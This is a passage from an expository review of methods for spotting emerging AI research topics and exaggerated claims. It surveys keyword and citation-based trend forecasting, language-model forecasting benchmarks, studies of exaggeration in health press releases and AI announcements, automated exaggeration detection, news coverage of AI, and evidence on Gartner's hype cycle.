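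As the conferences grow, it will again become easier for a topic's paper count to triple. ICLR accepted 5,357 papers in 2026, up from 3,704 in 2025 (ICLR, 2026). ICML accepted 6,352, according to official figures quoted in *ICML 2026 Review* (Xu, 2026), compared with 3,402 in Khanbayov and Kurban's data for 2025. Together the two conferences grew by 65% in a year. If all five conferences grew that fast for two years, a topic with a constant share of papers would have 2.7 times as many.

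A proper check would apply the same labels to the new papers and report shares as well as counts. Khanbayov and Kurban have published their code and topic counts, and Hugging Face hosts a list of ICML papers with author keywords, but nobody seems to have published this check. The 2026 proceedings could confirm some hits early but not false alarms, because every topic has until 2028 to triple.

### Looking for topics before they have names

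A keyword rule can't flag a topic until authors agree on what to call it. In *Early Detection of Research Trends*, Angelo Salatino looks for an earlier sign, a faster increase in collaboration between established research areas. He built a yearly network of computer science topics, linking two topics whenever papers covered both. He then compared the parts of the network around topics that were about to appear with the parts around a control group. Links strengthened faster around the future topics, which included deep learning and cloud computing.

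Salatino's system, Augur, uses this pattern in reverse. It searches the network for groups of topics whose links are strengthening together and treats each group as the possible ancestors of a new topic. In a test on 1,408 topics that first appeared between 2000 and 2011, it beat four alternative methods. Gracia reports that precision reached 86% and recall 76% in the early years, then fell. The developers attribute the fall to new topics that were not yet in their reference list.

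These scores are far higher than 27% and 63%, but they come from an easier test. A topic counted as new once it had five papers, whereas Khanbayov and Kurban required a topic with at least 10 papers to triple. A cluster could match a new topic by resembling its ancestors, and one cluster could match several topics. Salatino also added broader parent areas to both sides of the comparison, which makes matches easier to find. An analyst who received an alert from this method would learn that certain areas are converging, but would have to read the papers to find out what those areas are producing.

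Rahimi, Constantin and colleagues (2023), in *ATEM*, use citations to look for similar convergence in an archive of more than five million computer science articles. Their software groups articles into topics and follows each topic as its vocabulary changes. It links one topic to another whenever an article in the first cites an article in the second. It then converts each topic's links into a list of numbers, so that topics with similar patterns of links have similar numbers. Rahimi and colleagues treat such topics as candidates for a new interdisciplinary field.

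Tracking topics as their vocabulary changes avoids some of the labelling problems with conference keywords. But two topics can cite the same areas for years without merging, so an office would need to know how many candidate pairs eventually merge.

The Science4Cast competition, organised by the physicist Mario Krenn and others, tested link prediction. Entrants received a network of AI concepts and had to predict which unconnected pairs later papers would study together. These predictions are easy to check, but a thousand concepts make 499,500 pairs, most of which never appear together in a paper, so even a good ranking can give an analyst a long list of false alarms. A single paper is also enough to create a new link, even if no other paper ever studies the same pair.

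The 2022 indicator model stays closer to the usual definition of emergence. It scores AI keywords on attributes such as growth and novelty, and adds technological impact, measured with patents, and collaboration between different kinds of organisation. Users can see which attributes produced a high score, and patents may reveal interest from industry that citations miss. However, the study reports that the model identified topics emerging during the past period it examined, and it doesn't provide a hit rate for forecasts.

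### Forecasts with language models

Language models could help with the labelling problem because they can read thousands of abstracts and recognise the same idea in different words. *The Empowerment of Science of Science by Large Language Models* (2025) proposes using one to extract from each paper who does what to what, then building a network from the results to forecast research fronts. Other researchers have used language models to make the forecasts directly.

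Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, gave models the recent papers on 52 machine-learning topics and asked for five research ideas likely to appear next. They repeated this for 12 monthly cutoff dates, for a total of 624 rounds. A second language model judged whether any paper from roughly the next three months matched an idea in both problem and method. At least one of GPT-4.1's five ideas matched in 49% of rounds when it worked from recent abstracts, and in 76% when it worked from a short summary of the field. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, reached 95% with the summary.

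The 95% hit rate may overstate the models' foresight. Li and colleagues found that the Qwen2.5 models made broader forecasts than GPT-4.1, and a vague idea is more likely to match one of the 313 papers in an average round. They could not determine how much of the advantage came from vagueness. The scores for their own trained forecaster also changed substantially with the choice of judge, and the models may have seen some of the "future" papers in training. These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may forecast better, but the test would still reward broad answers.

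A stricter test, *BackTrend* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), produced much lower scores. It took 25 AI topics that were well established by 2024 and identified 66 "weak signals", specific problems or methods that had been obscure and then spread. For example, retrieval-augmented language models were a weak signal for large language models. Seven AI systems were given the name of each topic and asked to identify its early signals using only evidence from before 2024. The best system's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 10.1%.

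The systems often gave plausible answers that were too broad, or that were about something closely related to the right answer. Some of the answers marked wrong may have been real precursors that were missing from the reference list. But the systems had a large advantage over a horizon-scanning office, because they were given the topics that would become important.

To build their list, Zhou and colleagues first used an automatic filter to find terms with low, rising frequency and continued growth in 2024. The filter passed 125 candidates, but only 66 signals remained after two researchers reviewed them. So even with hindsight, a growth rule selected many items that specialists would not accept as precursors.

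Forecasting how much a topic will grow more directly matches what an office needs. *PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) assigned 98,000 AI papers to 202 topics and tested how well simple methods could predict the change in each topic's share from one year to the next. It measured the fit with R², which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one that does no better than giving every topic the true average change. Extending each topic's past trend in a straight line scored 0.15. The best method, which added up a citation-based score (the h-index) for everyone who wrote a topic's past papers, scored 0.17, so most of the variation remained unexplained.

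Citations to a topic's past papers had the highest correlation with the change in share, at 0.61, but an R² of −2.37. The method ranked the topics fairly well but estimated the size of their changes very poorly. An office could use it to decide what to read first, but shouldn't quote its growth figures. Ajith and colleagues did not try a language model on this task, so we don't know whether one would beat a straight line.

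## Exaggeration in papers, press releases and company announcements

Forecasts of paper counts do not show whether claims about a topic are exaggerated. Researchers have compared claims with the evidence for them most thoroughly in health, where a finding often passes from a journal article to a press release and then a newspaper, so the wording can be compared at each step.

### From journal article to news story

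Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, collected 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011. They matched each release to its journal article and to any national news coverage, which came to 668 stories. Coders then graded three kinds of statement:

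- **Advice:** four levels, from no advice to explicit advice to the reader.
- **Causal claims from correlational studies:** seven levels, from no stated relationship, through "associated with", "linked to", "might increase" and "can increase", to a flat "increases".
- **Claims about humans from research on animals, cells or simulations:** three levels, depending on whether the text presented the finding as non-human, implicitly human or explicitly human.

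A release or story counted as exaggerated if its grade was higher than the journal article's. For example, if an article reported that people who drink wine have higher rates of a cancer, a release stating that wine raises the risk would be an exaggeration, because wine drinkers may differ from others in other ways that affect their risk.

| Type of claim | Releases that exaggerated | News exaggerated after an exaggerated release | News exaggerated after other releases | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
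|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% | 6.5 (3.5 to 12) |
| Causal claims | 33% | 81% | 18% | 20 (7.6 to 51) |
| Claims about humans | 36% | 86% | 10% | 56 (15 to 211) |

News was about four and a half times as likely to exaggerate a causal claim if the press release had done so (81% against 18%). The odds ratio of roughly 20 is easy to misread as a ratio of these probabilities, but it compares odds. There were about 4.3 exaggerated stories for every story that was not exaggerated after releases with an exaggerated causal claim, and about 0.22 after other releases. The figure of 56 is also very imprecise, because only 48 of the releases on non-human research led to any news.

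Applying these rates to the number of stories in each group suggests that about seven in ten exaggerated causal claims in the news followed an exaggerated release, and that journalists added the rest. Press officers usually draft releases with the scientists and get their approval, so Sumner and colleagues place most of the responsibility on the scientists.

The coders measured exaggeration against the journal article and did not judge whether the article itself was right. If scientists overstated a result in the article and the press office repeated it, the coders recorded no exaggeration, so the true rates are probably higher.

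Exaggerated releases did not get significantly more news coverage. For causal claims, 57% of exaggerated releases led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others. The gap was also about seven percentage points for advice and for claims about humans. However, the confidence intervals include a benefit of more than 20 points, so the study does not rule out an advantage.

### Do press releases cause the exaggeration?

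These results are correlations. A study linking chocolate to good health might tempt both a press officer and a journalist who never read the release to overstate it. The comparison of coverage has a similar weakness. If press officers exaggerate most when a finding is dull, exaggeration might be raising coverage of dull findings to the level that more interesting ones get without it.

Replications have mostly confirmed the link between exaggeration in press releases and in news for causal claims. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) examined 534 releases from journals including *The Lancet*, *Nature* and *Science*. Exaggeration was less common than in the university releases, with exaggerated advice in 23% and exaggerated causal claims in 21%. When a release exaggerated, the odds of exaggerated news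 were 2.4 times higher for advice and 11 times higher for causal claims. Releases with exaggerated advice received less coverage (34% against 53%).

In *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (2019), Bratton, Adams and colleagues repeated the university study with releases from 2014 and 2015. News was again more likely to exaggerate when the press release did, with an odds ratio of 24 for causal claims and 27 for claims about humans, but the link disappeared for advice. One reason may be that the coding of advice was too crude. If a press officer added a warning not to eat too much chocolate, the coders counted it as exaggeration because the journal article had not mentioned it.

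The evidence on coverage is less consistent. Bratton and colleagues again found no significant advantage for exaggerated releases, but they cite a Dutch study in which such releases were 1.5 times as likely to make the news. The lower end of that study's confidence interval was 1.02, so the effect could be tiny. Bratton and colleagues also describe an experiment in which trainee journalists chose between releases that differed only in how strongly they claimed causation and whether they included a caveat. Neither difference seemed to affect the trainees' choices. The trainees most often explained their choices by the appeal of the topic and the size of its audience.

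Only a randomised trial can test directly whether changing a release changes the news. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, ran one with 312 releases from nine UK press offices. Before each release went out, they randomly assigned it to one of four groups:

1. They suggested wording that matched the evidence, such as "may increase" for a correlational study and "increases" for an experiment.
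2. They suggested adding a sentence on whether the study design could establish cause and effect.
3. They suggested both changes.
4. They suggested an irrelevant change, such as "beverage" for "drink".

Press offices could reject the suggestions, and Adams and colleagues compared the groups as randomised. News headlines matched the evidence in 56% of cases where the researchers had tried to correct the wording and 52% where they had not. This difference was statistically significant, but the differences for main claims (62% against 60%) and caveats (15% against 10%) were not.

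The results look much stronger when releases are compared as press offices issued them. News headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time when the release's headline did, and 32% of the time when it did not. A fifth of stories included a statement about cause and effect if the release had one, compared with fewer than 1% otherwise. However, this comparison loses the benefit of randomisation, because press offices that choose careful wording may differ in other ways.

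The randomised comparison was weak because many press offices were already writing carefully. Without the suggestions, 70% of headlines and 82% of main claims in the releases matched the evidence, compared with 76% and 91% with them. If the stronger results were entirely causal, these small changes to the releases would improve the news by only about two or three percentage points. The observed improvements of four and two points fit that explanation, but the trial was not sensitive enough to confirm it.

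Neither comparison showed that careful wording reduced coverage, so press officers have little reason to exaggerate, at least if their aim is to get a health study into the news.

Exaggeration in press releases may already have declined. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, compared releases from the first half of 2014 with those from the first half of 2015, just after the original study appeared. The share with overstated causal claims fell from 28% to 13%. But the share was 19% in 2011 by a similar measure, so 2014 may have been an unusually bad year.

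Bratton and colleagues also found that about 40% of 168 journal articles based on correlational evidence made causal claims, so even a press release that repeated those claims faithfully would mislead readers.

### Overclaiming in AI papers

AI papers have the same problem. In a 2020 review in the *BMJ*, Myura Nagendran and colleagues examined 81 non-randomised studies that compared deep learning with clinicians on medical images. In 61 of the abstracts, researchers wrote that the AI performed at least as well as the clinicians. Only six studies tested the AI in a real clinical setting, and half of the 81 compared it with four experts or fewer. The systems are now long out of date, so the review is evidence about how researchers reported their results rather than what medical AI can do today.

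Outside medicine, researchers often claim that their model is "state of the art", usually because it has the highest average score on a benchmark. Oh (2026) argues in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* that readers take this to mean the model is meaningfully better on most tasks. Suppose model A scores 70 on four tasks and 95 on a fifth, while model B scores 72 on the first four and 80 on the fifth. Model A has the higher average, 75 against 73.6, but scores lower on four of the five tasks.

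Oh examined ten public benchmarks and checked whether the top model's lead was large enough to matter, was consistent across tasks, and remained when a dataset was removed. More than half of the comparisons between top models failed at least one of these checks. The claim of a higher average was still true in those cases, so an analyst who checked only whether the numbers were correct would miss the problem.

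Researchers can also generalise too far from the model they tested. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts of AI evaluation papers generalise from particular models to AI as a whole. This can make AI look worse than it is. In a hypothetical example from the paper, researchers test a small, older model without letting it reason at length or search the web, then conclude that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A newspaper could repeat the conclusion when better models were already available. An office that looked only for inflated claims of success would miss this error and could dismiss a real capability shift.

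Other researchers have measured promotional language, which is much easier to count. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (Rangarajan and Krishnan, 2026) counted sensational words in abstracts from the NeurIPS conference. The rate rose from 1.10 per 100 words in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024, an increase of about 50%, or roughly one extra word in a 200-word abstract. It rose more slowly in preprints from other fields.

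The trend extends beyond AI. In *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025) searched the abstracts of 17 million papers for 139 promotional terms and found that their use had risen steadily in all 23 fields of study since 2000, and faster since 2023. The recent acceleration may partly reflect the spread of AI writing tools, which often produce words such as "groundbreaking".

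These counts are a poor measure of exaggeration because many of the words also have ordinary uses. The list that Cunningham and colleagues used includes "novel", "first", "robust" and "significant". In machine learning, "robust" often describes a system that still works when its inputs change, and "significant" may refer to a statistical test. In *Hype or not?* (Batalo, Shimomoto and Millar, 2025), annotators read words from a similar list in biomedical grant abstracts. They judged only about a third of the uses of "novel" and "first" to be promotional, compared with 82% for "innovative".

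A rise in promotional words is therefore evidence of a change in style, but not necessarily of more unsupported claims. A plainly written paper can also overclaim if its experiments don't test what it says they do.

### Company announcements

Much of the news about AI capabilities begins with a company announcement. Nobody seems to have compared a large sample of these announcements with the evidence behind them, as Sumner and colleagues did for university press releases. The rate of exaggeration in them is therefore unknown, and it can't be inferred from the health figures.

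One obstacle is that many AI announcements have no peer-reviewed article to serve as a baseline. Every university release in the health studies had one, but these announcements come with only a blog post, a demonstration or a technical report by the same company. The company chooses which tests to run and which results to publish, so a release that matched its report perfectly could still be misleading.

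A technical report can be enough to expose an exaggeration if it is detailed. When Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it gave the model's score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, as 90.0%, against 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. The announcement labelled the two scores as coming from different procedures. Gemini had sampled 32 chains of reasoning for each question, while GPT-4 had answered after seeing five examples. Google's technical report included the missing comparisons:

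| Procedure | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 chains of reasoning | 90.0% | 87.3% |
| Five examples | 83.7% | 86.4% |

Gemini led by less under the first procedure and trailed under the second. An analyst could have found this in the report in minutes. But Google also published a video in which Gemini seemed to respond to speech and live footage, and the benchmark scores couldn't help an analyst judge it. Google later confirmed to reporters that it had made the video using still images and written prompts.

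The kinds of exaggeration also differ. AI companies rarely give health advice or generalise from mice to people, so most of the coding scales for health research don't apply. A scale for AI announcements would need to cover exaggerations such as those in the table below, which uses invented examples.

| What the company tested | Stronger claim in the announcement |
|---|---|
| The model completed 60% of a set of programming tasks | The model can do a programmer's job |
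| The best of 32 attempts was correct | The model solves the problem |
| The system worked in one recorded demonstration | The system works reliably for customers |
| People chose the problem and corrected the result | The system made the discovery by itself |

Some claims also need to be checked against earlier research. In 2025, for example, an OpenAI executive presented GPT-5's answers to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős as new solutions, but GPT-5 had found them in existing papers.

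The findings on news coverage are especially unlikely to transfer to announcements by leading AI companies. About half of the university releases received no coverage, so exaggeration could have affected whether a release was covered. A leading AI company can expect coverage of a major launch however it words the announcement. It may also be trying to impress investors, customers and potential recruits, and the health studies didn't measure how exaggeration affects those groups.

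The link between how press releases and news stories are worded is more likely to carry over to AI, since it depends on journalists having little time to check their sources. This is a reasonable guess, but testing it would require pairing AI announcements with news stories and grading both for exaggeration.

### Automated exaggeration detection

Sumner and colleagues took three to four hours to code each set of article, press release and news stories by hand, so an office that wanted to monitor thousands of claims would need software for at least part of the work.

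Wright and Augenstein (2021), in *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases*, turned the coding into a task for a language model:

1. Pair a press release with the abstract of the paper it describes.
2. Find the sentence in each that states the main finding.
3. Grade the strength of each sentence: 0 for no relationship, 1 for a correlation, 2 for a hedged causal claim, and 3 for a direct causal claim.
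4. Compare the grades. If the release's grade is higher, it exaggerates. If it is lower, the release downplays the finding.

For example, "coffee is associated with better sleep" in an abstract has a grade of 1, and "coffee improves sleep" in a release has a grade of 3, so the software would report an exaggeration.

Wright and Augenstein built their benchmark from 663 pairs of press releases and abstracts that experts had already coded. The release exaggerated the finding in 144 pairs, downplayed it in 113, and matched the abstract in 406. The best version they tested had an F1 score of 61 out of 100, averaged over the three categories. A program that always answered "same" would score about 25, despite being right about 61% of the time.

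They also trained a model to compare the two sentences directly, without grading them first. It scored only 47, but it was trained on just 100 labelled pairs, whereas the best grading model was trained on those pairs and 4,500 graded sentences. One advantage of grading the sentences separately is that the training sentences don't have to come in matching pairs. Another is that the software can get both grades wrong and still identify the stronger claim.

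The software did worst when one text made a direct causal claim and the other made a hedged one. This is a serious weakness, because changing "may cause" to "causes" is a common form of exaggeration. The test was also easier than real use, since people had already picked out the sentences to compare. Wright and Augenstein expect worse results on releases that simplify the research more heavily.

Software that compares a press release only with the paper's abstract will miss any exaggeration the abstract already contains. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model grade the main claim in different parts of journal articles. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion.

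In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) instead compare claims in machine-learning papers with the body of each paper. They extracted 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS. Eight language models searched each paper for supporting text, tables and figures, then scored each claim from 0 (well supported) to 1 (clearly overstated). The models were slightly more critical on average when they also had the peer reviews.

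In one example, James and colleagues changed the wording of a claim but kept the evidence the same. A claim to "formally prove" a pattern scored 0.85, because the paper contained experiments but no proof, while a cautious version scored 0.1. This suggests that the method responds to the gap between claim and evidence as well as to enthusiastic vocabulary.

The automated scores are still only modestly accurate. Two specialists each checked 30 claims, and agreement between the human and automated scores was 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. James and colleagues then trained smaller models to reproduce the automated scores. The best reached 0.58 on a similar scale, up from 0.32 before training. They recommend using a high score as a prompt for human review, not as grounds for rejecting a paper.

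The method also assumes that the paper's evidence is sound. If a model had seen the test questions during training, its high score would be worthless as evidence of strong performance, but the software would still find a good match between the score and the claim.

Batalo and colleagues studied a narrower task, detecting promotional adjectives. They wrote rules for deciding whether an adjective is promotional, such as whether it could be removed without changing the meaning, and three annotators applied them to 550 sentences from biomedical grant abstracts. The annotators initially disagreed on 119 sentences and dropped 13 they could not settle. A small language model trained on the rest classified 86% of the test sentences correctly, compared with 82% for a person who had not seen the rules and 73% for simply calling every adjective promotional. The test had only about 108 sentences, so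 the model's lead over the person amounted to four sentences.

The annotators found "latest" and "emerging" the hardest words to label, because both can either describe a fact or advertise a project. This ambiguity complicates horizon scanning, where both words are common. Under the rules, "revolutionary" and "groundbreaking" always counted as promotional, even if the work deserved the description. Batalo and colleagues note that penicillin really was revolutionary, but that a reader can only know this after seeing its effects. A detector of this kind can therefore flag promotional language about a real breakthrough as readily as about a failure.

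Newer language models can read whole papers, but they can introduce their own errors. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) tested three of them on research questions made by altering the question a published paper had addressed. The models often overstated how much of the new question the existing paper answered. An office relying on such an answer might dismiss a new line of research as old.

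Most of these errors disappeared when the same models were asked to check each cited paper separately. On the questions that differed most from the original papers, the models rejected 120 of their 138 wrong claims of a close match. On questions with only one change, they kept 230 of 245 correct claims.

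## How the news covers AI, and whether attention follows a hype cycle

An office can count news articles as easily as papers. But interpreting a surge in enthusiastic coverage as a sign of hype, or a fall in coverage as a sign that a technology has disappointed, requires assumptions about how newspapers write about AI and how attention to a technology usually develops.

### Industry-led or cautious?

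Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018), in *An Industry-Led Debate*, analysed eight months of reporting on AI in six mainstream UK outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements or initiatives. Industry supplied 33% of the sources, nearly twice as many as universities and six times as many as government. According to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, 12% of the articles mentioned Elon Musk. Journalists presented AI as a solution to problems from cancer to coffee delivery, and rarely asked whether it was the best solution.

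*How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, a later review by Nielsen, came to a similar conclusion about the wider research. In Canada, for example, researchers found that news organisations covered AI more as business than as science and quoted very few critics. Another group's review of 30 published studies found that most reported positive evaluations of AI and an economic framing. Nielsen also worked on the UK study, so his review is not an independent check on it. Most of the research he cites predates the boom in generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content).

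Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, found more caution in three US newspapers. They selected 208 articles from July 2021 to June 2022 in which AI was a main subject and appeared in the title or first paragraph. Three graduate students coded each article for 40 variables, including whether benefits or costs dominated. They also recorded "hype rhetoric", meaning extremely positive or grandiose expectations, and "disappointment rhetoric", meaning statements that AI had fallen short of earlier expectations. The coders' agreement was high, generally above 0.80 out of 1.

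Most articles expressed neither hype nor disappointment, and disappointment was more common than hype. Hype often appeared in one or two sentences connected to someone from industry who was developing the product. More than half of the articles (53%) mentioned shortcomings of AI, 57% mentioned that it worked well, and some did both. Only five articles mentioned possible massive job losses.

| Articles | Number | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
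|---|---|---|---|
| All | 208 | 46% | 37% |
| *The Wall Street Journal* | 100 | 58% | 27% |
| *The New York Times* | 60 | 38% | 43% |
| *The Washington Post* | 48 | 29% | 50% |
| Citing only people invested in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Citing invested people and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Citing nobody invested in the product | 41 | 12% | 71% |

"Invested" people include company staff and university researchers who work on the system. The overall lead for benefits comes from *The Wall Street Journal*, which supplied almost half the sample. If each newspaper counted equally, benefits would dominate in 42% of articles and costs in 40%.

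João Magalhães and Rik Smit also question whether journalists simply hype AI. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes their study of coverage in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. They found fascination with systems such as ChatGPT, but also conflict between governments, companies, experts and citizens, and comparisons of AI with nuclear weapons. The coverage repeatedly presented AI's impact as unavoidable but its direction as uncertain. Magalhães argues that this framing still served large technology companies, because it left little room for people who wanted to resist the technology altogether.

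### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers measured different things. Brennen and colleagues looked at who sets the agenda, while Vicsek and colleagues looked at how grand the language is. These can differ, since a newspaper can report a product launch in sober language and still let the company choose the subject.

The US newspapers also look industry-led by the British measure. Of the 208 articles, 155 (75%) cited someone from a company or business, and 167 (80%) cited someone invested in the product. These percentages can't be compared directly with the British 33%, which is a share of all sources rather than articles, but they suggest that the two groups of researchers would have disagreed less if they had coded the same articles. *AI Hype in Journalism* takes the broader view that hype is embedded in journalism's norms and narratives, so a newspaper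 could contribute to it through its choice of stories.

Vicsek and colleagues also count a period as hype only if it has both grandiose language and rising coverage. The same enthusiastic article could therefore be part of a hype period in one year but not in another, depending on how much other newspapers wrote. This definition suits research on public attention, but it's less useful to an analyst who wants to know whether a particular claim is exaggerated.

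The period studied also matters. The three US newspapers published very few AI articles from 2010 to 2015. Coverage rose from about 2016, peaked in 2019 and then declined before surging in 2023. The British study appeared while coverage was still rising, whereas Vicsek and colleagues studied a year when it had fallen. They cite some later studies that found coverage emphasized risks more after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and one that found positive coverage still dominated. Many of those studies examined only headlines or parts of articles because there were too many articles to code in full.

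The choice of newspaper clearly matters, since *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Washington Post* differed by 29 percentage points in the same year under the same coding. But nobody applied that coding to the British outlets, so it's impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from the outlet, the period or the definition.

These studies don't establish how common hype is, if hype means claims that go beyond the evidence. They classified sources, framing and language, but measuring hype would also require comparing each claim with what the system could do. Cautious articles can also be inaccurate, by understating what a system can do. OpenAI finished training the GPT-3.5 models behind ChatGPT in early 2022, midway through the year that Vicsek and colleagues studied. Newspapers were writing less about AI that year than in 2019 and often lowering expectations.

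### Hype and trust

Exaggeration might decline if audiences stopped believing people who exaggerate. *The hype effect* describes an experiment in which 622 US participants each watched one of ten video segments about self-driving cars or finance. The researchers varied the level of hype (none, low or high), the outcomes shown (good or bad) and the source (neutral, an international broadcaster or a scientific institution). Participants rated the credibility of the scientists, the journalists and the source.

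The amount of hype had little direct effect on how credible the scientists seemed. Ratings of journalists and sources depended more on viewers' existing attitudes to AI, their emotions and who the source was. More anxious viewers rated everyone lower.

The researchers randomly assigned the videos but not viewers' anxiety levels, so people who already distrusted AI may have been both more anxious and more critical. With only about 62 viewers per video, the experiment could also have missed small effects. It tested only a single exposure, so it doesn't show whether years of broken promises reduce trust. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*, a national panel survey from 2023 to 2025, found that US adults viewed AI scientists less favourably than climate scientists or scientists in general. The difference came mainly from a belief that AI research causes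 unintended consequences, which is a separate concern from exaggeration.

On this evidence, a scientist or company may lose little credibility with the public by overstating one result, so an office shouldn't assume that a source has been careful just because people still trust it.

### Gartner's curve

The Hype Cycle, a chart that the consulting firm Gartner introduced in 1995, is the best-known version of the idea that excitement about a technology collapses and then partly recovers. Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, describe the chart's stages for business customers deciding when to buy.

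| Stage | What happens | Share of target users who have adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| Technology trigger | A breakthrough, demonstration or press release draws publicity, usually before a usable product exists | None |
| Peak of inflated expectations | Suppliers multiply, and problems with early products begin to show | Almost none |
| Trough of disillusionment | Trials fail publicly, the media lose interest and suppliers merge or close | Under 5% |
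| Slope of enlightenment | Products improve and users learn where they work | Rises towards 30% |
| Plateau of productivity | Mainstream adoption begins | About 30% and rising |

Media speculation causes the first rise in the hype cycle curve, and better performance and growing adoption cause the second. Linden and Fenn expect most technologies to follow this pattern because "the invariant in the equation is people, not the technology".

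Gartner's analysts decide by consensus where to place each technology on the Hype Cycle. They give more weight to the amount of hype early in the cycle, and to performance and adoption later. The Irish Times' *Charting innovations' path along the 'Hype Cycle'* lists stock market activity, media citations and client enquiries among the inputs. There is no published formula, so outsiders can't reproduce the placements.

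The vertical axis of the 2003 hype cycle chart is "visibility", while THE Journal's *Cloud AI Slides to Rock Bottom in Gartner 'Hype Cycle'* (2024) describes the 2024 chart as plotting expectations over time. News counts measure visibility, which can rise while expectations fall if newspapers report a series of failures.

Linden and Fenn also allow for many exceptions. "Fast-track" technologies such as instant messaging skip the peak and trough. "Phoenix" technologies, including AI, go through enthusiasm and disappointment repeatedly, and "ghost" technologies stay in the trough for years because few people want them. Others become obsolete before they reach the plateau. The timing also varies. Linden and Fenn give five to eight years for a normal technology, but Gartner's Mark Raskino gives a range of 10 to 30 years, according to The Irish Times. Because the model permits so many paths and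 speeds, it is hard to name a history that would contradict it.

### Does attention follow the curve?

Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, examined Gartner's reports on energy and utilities from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies. For three of these (tidal power, solar panels, and power stations that turn coal or other fuel into gas before burning it), they compared Gartner's results with the number of news articles and internet searches. They strongly criticised Gartner's method and proposed a mathematical model that would let its analysts use measurements to place technologies on the curve. Three technologies are too few to show how often attention follows the curve, but the criticism of the method doesn't depend on that number.

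In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for the cycle in Gartner's own technology databases and found inconsistencies with the company's reports. They suggest looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within other models of how technologies develop, without assuming that every technology goes through all three.

van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013), in *Comparing technological hype cycles*, studied internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance at less extreme cold than earlier ones. They concluded that patterns of hype "vary a lot". Since they chose three technologies that had all been through a period of hype, even this favourable sample did not produce one standard curve.

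The broadest review comes from Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist who went through every Gartner Hype Cycle for emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016. He explains in Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016) that he wrote it because he had found no retrospective of the charts. Velcro City's *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation* quotes his conclusion that the median technology doesn't follow the cycle, which implies that at least half don't. He thinks people believe technologies follow it because many in use today were once overhyped, and people remember their histories as neater than they were. *Worth Reading* (2020) lists his other lessons, including that many technologies simply die and that major ones can go unnoticed even as they become mainstream.

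Mullany's evidence is Gartner's placements rather than independent counts of attention. Gartner puts every technology somewhere on the same curve, so a single chart can't show that a technology has departed from it. A reader has to compare editions to see whether each technology advances, disappears or moves backwards.

Cloud AI services, which companies rent over the internet, did move backwards on Gartner's hype cycle, from the slope of enlightenment in 2023 to the bottom of the trough in 2024. THE Journal quotes Gartner's explanation that many new services based on generative AI had come to market, and that customers had problems with their capacity, reliability and cost. The old label now covered a new technology, much as research on language models changed the content of "reinforcement learning" papers.

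### Recognising a peak in time

To be useful to an office, the hype cycle model must identify a peak before attention falls. AI's record is discouraging. In August 2016, Gartner put machine learning at the peak (Bushell-Embling, 2016, *Machine learning, blockchain reaching peak hype*), but AI coverage in the three US newspapers was only starting to rise, and it grew until 2019. Machine learning is a narrower label than AI, so this doesn't prove Gartner wrong, but an analyst who expected attention to AI to fall would have waited three years.

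AI coverage fell after 2019, then surged in 2023 after the release of ChatGPT. The clear decline had looked like the start of a trough, and a few commentators suggested that AI was entering another "winter", but it didn't show that 2019 had been the main peak. Vicsek and colleagues conclude that AI coverage has followed a more complicated path than a single peak and collapse.

Search data have the same problem. Google Trends, the usual source, sets the highest point in the chosen period to 100 and scales everything else to match. A chart drawn in 2020 might show a topic peaking at 100 in 2019. If searches later grew to five times that level, the same chart drawn in 2023 would show 2019 as 20. People also search for a product's name to open it, so searches for "ChatGPT" partly measure use rather than curiosity or expectations.

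Gartner deserves some credit for noticing generative AI early. The term appeared in one of its hype cycle reports in 2020, about two years before pitches about it filled Goldman's inbox, according to her article *Generative AI is getting kicked off its pedestal* (Goldman, 2024). But each chart covers many technologies, so one success doesn't show how many of the others never caught on.

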